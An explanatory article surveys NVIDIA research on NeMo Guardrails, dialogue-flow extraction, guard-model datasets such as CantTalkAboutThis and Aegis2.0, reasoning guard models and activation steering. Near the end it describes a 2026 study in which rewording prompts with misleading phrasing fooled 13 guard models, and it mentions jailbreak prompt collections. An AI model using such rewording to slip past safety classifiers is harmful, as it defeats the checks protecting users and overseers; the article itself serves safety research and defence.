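NVIDIA now promotes the toolkit mainly for AI agents. It advertises that running up to five rails in parallel improves an application's compliance with policy by 40 to 50 per cent and adds about half a second of delay. On the project's GitHub page, NVIDIA lists rails for inputs, outputs, dialogue, retrieved documents and the tools an agent uses. It also warns that the built-in rails may not be suitable for every product.

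The dialogue flows seem to have become less central. A newer engine in the toolkit runs input and output rails without them, and NVIDIA's *Release Notes* for a 2025 version state that the flows do not support advanced reasoning models. In one of NVIDIA's current examples, a trained topic-control model blocks a political question at the input stage, whereas the 2023 design used a flow for this.

### Extracting flows from old conversations

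Colang made flows easier to write, but someone still had to work out what they should contain. Many companies already have thousands of transcripts of staff dealing with the same few problems. In *Unsupervised Extraction of Dialogue Policies from Conversations*, Sreedhar, Rebedea and Parisien (2024) tried to derive the flows from such transcripts. A dialogue policy, in their sense, is a set of rules for what the assistant should do at each point, and can be written as a Colang flow.

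Their method first gives every user and assistant turn a canonical form. They had text-davinci-003 label 200 customer-service conversations, then used the labels to p-tune a 43-billion-parameter NVIDIA model, which labelled the rest. The model might describe the same intent as "request order progress" in one place and "inquire location of order" in another, so they grouped similar phrases and replaced each with the most common one in its group.

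They then combined all the conversations about a task into a graph. Each canonical form is a point, or node, and an arrow from one node to another carries a number, or weight, showing how often the second followed the first. The main flow runs from the most common opening to the most common ending. To find it, they looked for the path whose weakest link is as strong as possible. If w(e) is the weight of arrow e, the strength of a path P is

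F(P) = the smallest w(e) on P,

and the method chooses the path with the largest F(P).

Suppose one path through a product return has arrows with weights of 60, 55 and 70, and another has 90, 10 and 95. The second has the higher total, 195 against 185, but hardly anyone took its middle step. The method chooses the first because its lowest weight is 55, and the second's is 10. In the tests, this rule did much better than choosing the longest path or the one with the highest total.

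A single path leaves out some customers, such as those who have forgotten their account number. The method therefore looks for steps that branch off the main path and differ enough from what would normally come next. It follows the strongest path from each of these steps to the end of the conversation and keeps the paths that differ enough from the main path. Colang can express such a digression with the keyword "when".

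Sreedhar and colleagues compared the graph method with asking OpenAI's gpt-4-turbo to find the most common path in the same labelled conversations. They measured how closely each result matched conversations that neither method had been given. The graph method's BLEU scores, which measure overlapping wording and have a maximum of 100, were 27.9 on one dataset and 30.1 on the other, compared with 26.3 and 28.5 for gpt-4-turbo. Adding one digression raised the graph method's scores by a little under a point. In the first dataset, where conversations averaged 19 turns, the graph method's flow matched about 6.1 turns in the right order and gpt-4-turbo's matched 5.6.

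These advantages are small, and a better prompt might have reduced them. Eight people with training in the field also compared flows and conversations from five tasks, without knowing which method had produced each flow. They rated 73 per cent of the steps in the graph method's flows as relevant, compared with 69 per cent for gpt-4-turbo, but the two methods covered almost the same share of the conversations. Gpt-4-turbo was rated higher on three of the five tasks. The researchers had deliberately included two of each method's best tasks, so this result does not show which would win more often overall. On the automatic measures, the graph method won on more than 60 per cent of tasks.

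The better argument for the graph is that designers can see where a flow came from, change its length and choose which digressions to include. The graph also gives the same result every time, although gpt-4-turbo's scores varied by less than a point when the researchers shuffled the conversations.

Both methods depended on the original labels, and in a check of 20 conversations the p-tuned model got only 70 per cent of the users' intents right. Sreedhar and colleagues therefore recommend using the method to produce a first draft, which a designer should always inspect. One of their own examples needs correcting: in the flow extracted for playing media, the user asks for a song, gives its name and confirms the request, and the assistant replies that the movie is playing. The graph records only which step followed which, so a path can begin in conversations about songs and end in conversations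 about films.

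## Safety datasets and guard models, 2024 to 2026

The safety checks in NeMo Guardrails originally worked by asking a general-purpose LLM a yes-or-no question. A guard model is trained to judge whether a prompt or response breaks a safety or topic policy. It can be much smaller than the LLM it protects, which makes each check faster and cheaper, and it learns from thousands of labelled examples instead of a few sentences in a prompt. These examples are hard to get. Several existing collections contained text from OpenAI's models, and OpenAI's terms of use rule out training commercial products on it. Starting in 2024, Parisien and others at NVIDIA built their own datasets.

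### Staying on topic

In *CantTalkAboutThis*, Sreedhar, Rebedea and colleagues (2024) created a dataset to teach models to turn away harmless questions that a developer doesn't want them to answer. For example, a bank may well not want its chatbot to answer a customer's question about the history of the Federal Reserve. The approach has the same purpose as the politics flow in Colang, except that the developer writes the rules in ordinary English.

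An LLM wrote almost all of the data. The researchers had it invent 60 scenarios in each of nine domains, such as scheduling an eye exam in the health domain. For each scenario, it wrote detailed instructions for a chatbot and two conversations that followed them, 1,080 conversations in all. It then wrote five "distractors" for each conversation and chose where to insert them. A distractor is a user message meant to draw the chatbot off its subject, such as "How do I get my pilot's license?" just after the chatbot has booked a flight. In the correct reply, the chatbot always apologized and said it could answer only questions related to the scenario.

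The dataset has two versions, one generated with OpenAI's GPT-4-turbo and one with the open model Mixtral. The researchers expected the Mixtral version to be usable commercially. Mixtral often produced distractors that were on topic, so they filtered its output with a model trained on the GPT-4-turbo version.

They used the data to train a 43-billion-parameter NVIDIA model, then tested it on banking, which they had left out of the training data. The trained model rejected 99 per cent of the distractors that GPT-4 had written, compared with 74 per cent for GPT-4-turbo. But two-thirds of these distractors simply changed the subject, so two experts in dialogue systems wrote harder ones for 20 of the conversations. For example, when someone has just booked a flight to Miami, a question about beaches there is harder to recognise as off topic than a request for a book recommendation.

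The table shows the results on the experts' distractors. F1 is again out of 100, and here it combines the first two columns of figures.

| Model | Distractors turned away | Right when it turned a message away | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-turbo | 52.5% | 94.5% | 67.5 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 38.3% | 88.3% | 53.5 |
| NVIDIA 43B, before this training | 10.1% | 62.5% | 17.9 |
| NVIDIA 43B, trained on the GPT-4 version | 74.7% | 96.1% | 84.0 |
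| NVIDIA 43B, trained on the Mixtral version | 94.9% | 80.3% | 87.0 |
| Llama 3 8B, before this training | 16.1% | 100% | 27.8 |
| Llama 3 8B, trained on the Mixtral version | 81.0% | 96.4% | 88.5 |

In the last row, a small open model trained on a small synthetic dataset did much better than GPT-4-turbo, which is the best argument for guard models. But the gap is probably somewhat overstated. Sreedhar and colleagues scored replies by looking for phrases such as "I am sorry" and "related to the scenario". All the models were instructed to use the standard apology, but only the trained ones had learned it from examples, so a model that steered the customer back with different wording could have scored lower. Asking GPT-4-turbo to reason step by step also raised its F1 to 72.

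The training unexpectedly helped with content moderation too. When the researchers gave the 43-billion-parameter model the instructions for Llama Guard, Meta's guard model, it identified toxic messages about as well as Llama Guard did, without any training on content moderation. It also scored 97 per cent on SimpleSafetyTests, although that test contains only harmful prompts and so cannot measure false alarms. Content moderation and the task the model was trained on both involve comparing a message with a written policy, which may be why practice at one helped with the other.

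### Aegis and Aegis2.0

The NVIDIA researcher Shaona Ghosh led the work on harmful content. She wrote the first paper, *AEGIS* (2024), with Prasoon Varshney, Erick Galinkin and Parisien. *AEGIS* introduced a dataset of about 26,000 exchanges between people and LLMs, which human annotators labelled using 13 critical and 9 less common risk categories. The team trained several guard models on this data and proposed combining the models with a "no-regret" method. Such a method adjusts how much it relies on each model as results come in, so that over time it performs on average about as well as the best single model.

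*Aegis2.0* (Ghosh, Varshney and colleagues, 2025) enlarged the dataset to 34,248 samples, of which 16,880 are prompts alone and 17,368 are prompts with responses. The prompts came from existing collections, including one of "jailbreaks", prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. Most of the responses came from Mistral 7B, an early open model that complied with many harmful requests. Because newer models usually refuse, the team had Google's Gemma 2 write 5,200 refusals.

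Twelve people annotated the data. Each item received at least three judgements, and the annotators agreed about 74 per cent of the time. They could mark a conversation as safe, as needing caution, or as belonging to one or more of 12 hazard categories, such as violence, privacy, and suicide and self-harm. If none fitted, they could describe the problem in their own words, similar to the way canonical forms had avoided a fixed list. The team later sorted these descriptions into nine finer categories, including fraud, malware and unauthorised advice.

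The annotators labelled each conversation as a whole. If a user asked how to build a weapon and the chatbot declined, the conversation was unsafe because of the request, even though the response was safe. A "jury" of three LLMs therefore judged the response separately in every conversation the annotators had marked unsafe, and the majority decided its label.

Ghosh and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on the result, then removed parts of the recipe to see which mattered. Each row of the table also leaves out everything removed in the rows above it. Each score averages four results on outside tests, two for prompts and two for responses.

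| Training data | Average F1 |
|---|---|
| Aegis2.0 with topic-following data | 81.6 |
| Without the topic-following data | 80.8 |
| Without the refusals | 80.3 |
| Without the nine finer categories | 78.7 |
| Without the jury's labels | 65.3 |

The jury made by far the biggest difference. Without it, the training data included polite refusals labeled "unsafe".

Llama Guard 3 8B, which Meta built from the same base model, averaged 76.4, and WildGuard, the strongest competitor, averaged 82.8. WildGuard's training collection is much larger, at about 92,000 samples, and most of it came from GPT-4. Three of the four tests are closely related to that collection, which favours WildGuard. On the fourth, from OpenAI, the full Aegis2.0 recipe scored 81.0 and WildGuard 72.1. But the three related tests may also favour the jury, because Ghosh and colleagues chose its members and their prompts for how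 well they agreed with WildGuard.

The topic-following data came from CantTalkAboutThis and added less than a point to the average. It helped more when the policy contained categories that were absent from training. F1 rose from 72.2 to 74.8 for financial advice, from 87.5 to 89.0 for legal advice, from 89.5 to 94.1 for medical advice, and from 69.9 to 77.2 for requests for explicit images. The test prompts for these categories were synthetic, and prompts from real users might be harder to classify. A company that wants to add its own rule needs a model that can apply categories it wasn't trained on, since retraining for each new rule would be expensive.

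### Reasoning before judging

By 2025, LLMs that wrote out their reasoning had become much better at mathematics and programming. Earlier studies had found that reasoning could also help guard models. In *Safety Through Reasoning*, Sreedhar, Rebedea and Parisien (2025) investigated how much reasoning a guard model needs and what resources that reasoning uses.

They gave the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 an exchange, the safety policy and the correct label, and had it explain the label. The explanations averaged 15 sentences. Some were repetitive or mentioned that the answer had been supplied, so the researchers filtered those out and regenerated them. They then trained Llama 3.1 8B on WildGuard's data, either to give the label directly or to write an explanation first.

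The table compares the resulting models on standard safety tests and on custom policies. A custom policy might forbid tax advice, or allow slurs in a game and graphic descriptions in legal work. The dual-mode model was trained on examples that were half with reasoning and half without, so a developer can switch reasoning on or off.

| Guard model | Standard tests (F1) | Custom policies (F1) |
|---|---|---|
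| No reasoning | 83.2 | 84.5 |
| Full reasoning | 84.1 | 87.8 |
| One sentence of reasoning | 84.1 | 85.4 |
| Dual-mode, reasoning off | 84.7 | 85.5 |
| Dual-mode, reasoning on | 84.6 | 86.8 |

Reasoning raised scores on the standard tests by about a point, and one sentence of reasoning worked as well as fifteen. The gain was larger on custom policies, where a model may have to follow the rule it is given over what it learned in training, and longer explanations helped on these policies. The custom-policy scores are also noisier, varying by about 1.3 points between repeated runs of the full-reasoning model.

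Without reasoning, the model took an average of 0.019 seconds per item on eight A100 chips. Full reasoning increased this time by 171 per cent, to about 0.05 seconds, while one-sentence reasoning increased it by 35 per cent. These averages come from processing many requests together, so a single user would probably wait longer for an answer. The dual-mode model looks like the best compromise for most applications. With reasoning off, it was as fast as an ordinary guard model and slightly more accurate, and a developer could turn reasoning on for an unfamiliar policy.

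Mixing in the topic-following data helped again, raising the custom-policy score from 87.1 to 89.3 in one comparison. It raised the one-sentence model's score from 85.4 to 87.6, almost as high as full reasoning scored without the extra data.

The reasoning models also needed few training examples. Training on 5,000 matched training on the whole set on the standard tests. With 500 examples, the average score was only 74.6 after the usual five passes, but fifty passes through one set of 500 brought it to 82.8. Sreedhar and colleagues attribute this efficiency to reasoning. They may be right, but the main comparison has no model trained on 5,000 examples without reasoning, so it is hard to tell how much of the original data was redundant.

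To find difficult examples, they had a trained guard model judge each example four times. It judged 85 per cent of them correctly every time. Extra training on those it got right only two or three times improved the standard score by about half a point, while reinforcement learning on the difficult examples made the overall score worse. All the data were in English, and the researchers did not thoroughly check whether the explanations were sound. Because DeepSeek-R1 had the answer before it wrote each explanation, some explanations may be justifications after the fact.

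### Steering a model and teaching the methods

An application normally blocks a message that its guard model flags as unsafe, which is awkward for a video-game character, for example, that has to keep talking. In *SafeSteer*, which Parisien also co-authored, Ghosh, Ziser and colleagues (2025) tried changing the LLM's activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. For each risk category, they calculated v, the average activations for safe texts minus the average for unsafe texts. While the LLM wrote its answer, they added a multiple of v to the activations at one layer, leaving the trained parameters unchanged. When asked for the easiest way to win a fight, the unsteered model suggested killing the opponent, while the steered one recommended fighting fairly. In the best results for Llama 3 8B, the share of unsafe responses about hate, harassment and violence fell from 92.5 per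 cent to zero, but for Llama 2 7B on adult content it fell only from 70 to 60 per cent. In some settings the answers also became less helpful or coherent. The researchers concluded that the method was not good enough to be an application's only safety filter.

Ghosh's page in the ACL Anthology, *Shaona Ghosh*, lists four works with Parisien, more than with anyone else, though the first Aegis paper is not among them. One of the four is *Guardrails and Security for LLMs* (Rebedea, Derczynski and colleagues, 2025), a tutorial at the Association for Computational Linguistics' annual meeting in Vienna in July 2025. It covered safety datasets, attacks on LLMs and the control of long conversations. Its ten authors included Yejin Choi and Yulia Tsvetkov, and the tutorial's website, *Guardrails and Security for LLMs* (2025), lists affiliations with NVIDIA, the Allen Institute for AI and four universities.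 Parisien is the last author on CantTalkAboutThis, both Aegis papers, *Safety Through Reasoning* and SafeSteer. The last author is often the person who supervised the work, but the papers do not describe Parisien's role.

### NVIDIA's guard models

Parisien appears to have had a role in releasing NVIDIA's topic-control model. NVIDIA's *llama-3.1-nemoguard-8b-topic-control* describes the model as a version of Llama 3.1 8B trained on topic-following data from Mixtral. An account named "cparisien", which matches the email address on Parisien's papers, created the model's public repository in January 2025 and, according to NVIDIA's *Upload adapter weights*, accepted Sreedhar's upload of the trained weights. NVIDIA's *Llama 3.1 NemoGuard 8B TopicControl NIM* describes the service built on this model and gives the dataset's size as 10 thousand dialogue samples. The paper gives 1,080 conversations,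 so NVIDIA may be counting each conversation several times with different distractors.

NVIDIA also used the Aegis data in products. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, a 2025 review, quotes NVIDIA as saying that it screens prompts for Cosmos, its video-generating software, with a list of blocked words and a version of Llama Guard trained on Aegis. NVIDIA also trained a content-safety service for NeMo Guardrails on the Aegis data, and offers it alongside the topic-control service and one that detects jailbreaks.

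A guard model from November 2025 matches the research most closely. NVIDIA's *Nemotron-Content-Safety-Reasoning-4B Overview* (2025) describes a 4-billion-parameter model with optional reasoning. NVIDIA trained it on CantTalkAboutThis and Nemotron Content Safety Dataset V2, which is probably Aegis2.0 under a new name. The explanations came from the open model Qwen3-32B instead of DeepSeek-R1. NVIDIA's *Nemotron Content Safety Reasoning Deployment* shows developers how to run the model inside NeMo Guardrails, where it can replace the yes-or-no prompts used in 2023.

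A later project involving Ghosh but not Parisien adapted the English data for eight other languages, producing 386,661 samples and a multilingual guard model. NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Content Safety*, released in March 2026, classifies images as well as text. Its successor, Nemotron 3.5, accepts custom policies and has an optional reasoning mode. LabIndex's third-party listing, *Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety*, includes CantTalkAboutThis among the model's companion datasets, but that does not establish that NVIDIA trained the model on it.

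### Independent comparisons and reworded prompts

Researchers outside NVIDIA also use Aegis2.0. Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026) used it for training and testing in *GuardReasoner-Omni*, and compared their own guard model with many others. The two NVIDIA models in the comparison were competitive in 2026 but no longer among the best. On text prompts, NVIDIA's reasoning model averaged 80.0 and its multilingual model 79.5, ahead of WildGuard at 77.1 but behind the best version of Qwen3Guard at 84.3. On responses, they scored 71.1 and 72.9, below WildGuard's 74.7 and Qwen3Guard's best score of 78.8.

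More seriously, guard models in general can misclassify a prompt when its wording changes but its meaning doesn't. Yusuke Hirota, Ghosh, Yu-Chiang Frank Wang and Ryo Hachiuma tested 13 of them in a 2026 paper listed on *Shaona Ghosh*. They suspected that guard models learn to associate certain phrases and sentence structures with safe or harmful prompts, regardless of meaning. Their software rewrote prompts to include expressions associated with the wrong label while keeping the meaning the same. Average F1 fell from 77.83 to 40.25, and on these prompts the guard models often did no better than the LLMs they were built from.

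The rewording was designed to fool the models, so ordinary users would not cause such a large drop. But people trying to get around a guard model will also choose their words carefully, so high scores on standard tests are weak evidence that the model would stop them. The abstract does not name the 13 models, so NVIDIA's may or may not be among them. Parisien is not an author, and the papers by Parisien described here were all written earlier, so they contain no reply to this one.

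As of March 2026, *Christopher Parisien* listed no papers from that year. All the safety papers discussed here are joint work, so the opinions in them belong to the authors as a group. The papers repeatedly recommend combining several kinds of protection, as the NeMo Guardrails paper had. *CantTalkAboutThis* also warned that the same training could be used to impose biases or scripted answers on a model. Guard models carry a similar risk because they enforce whatever policy their owners write, even if it is a bad one.
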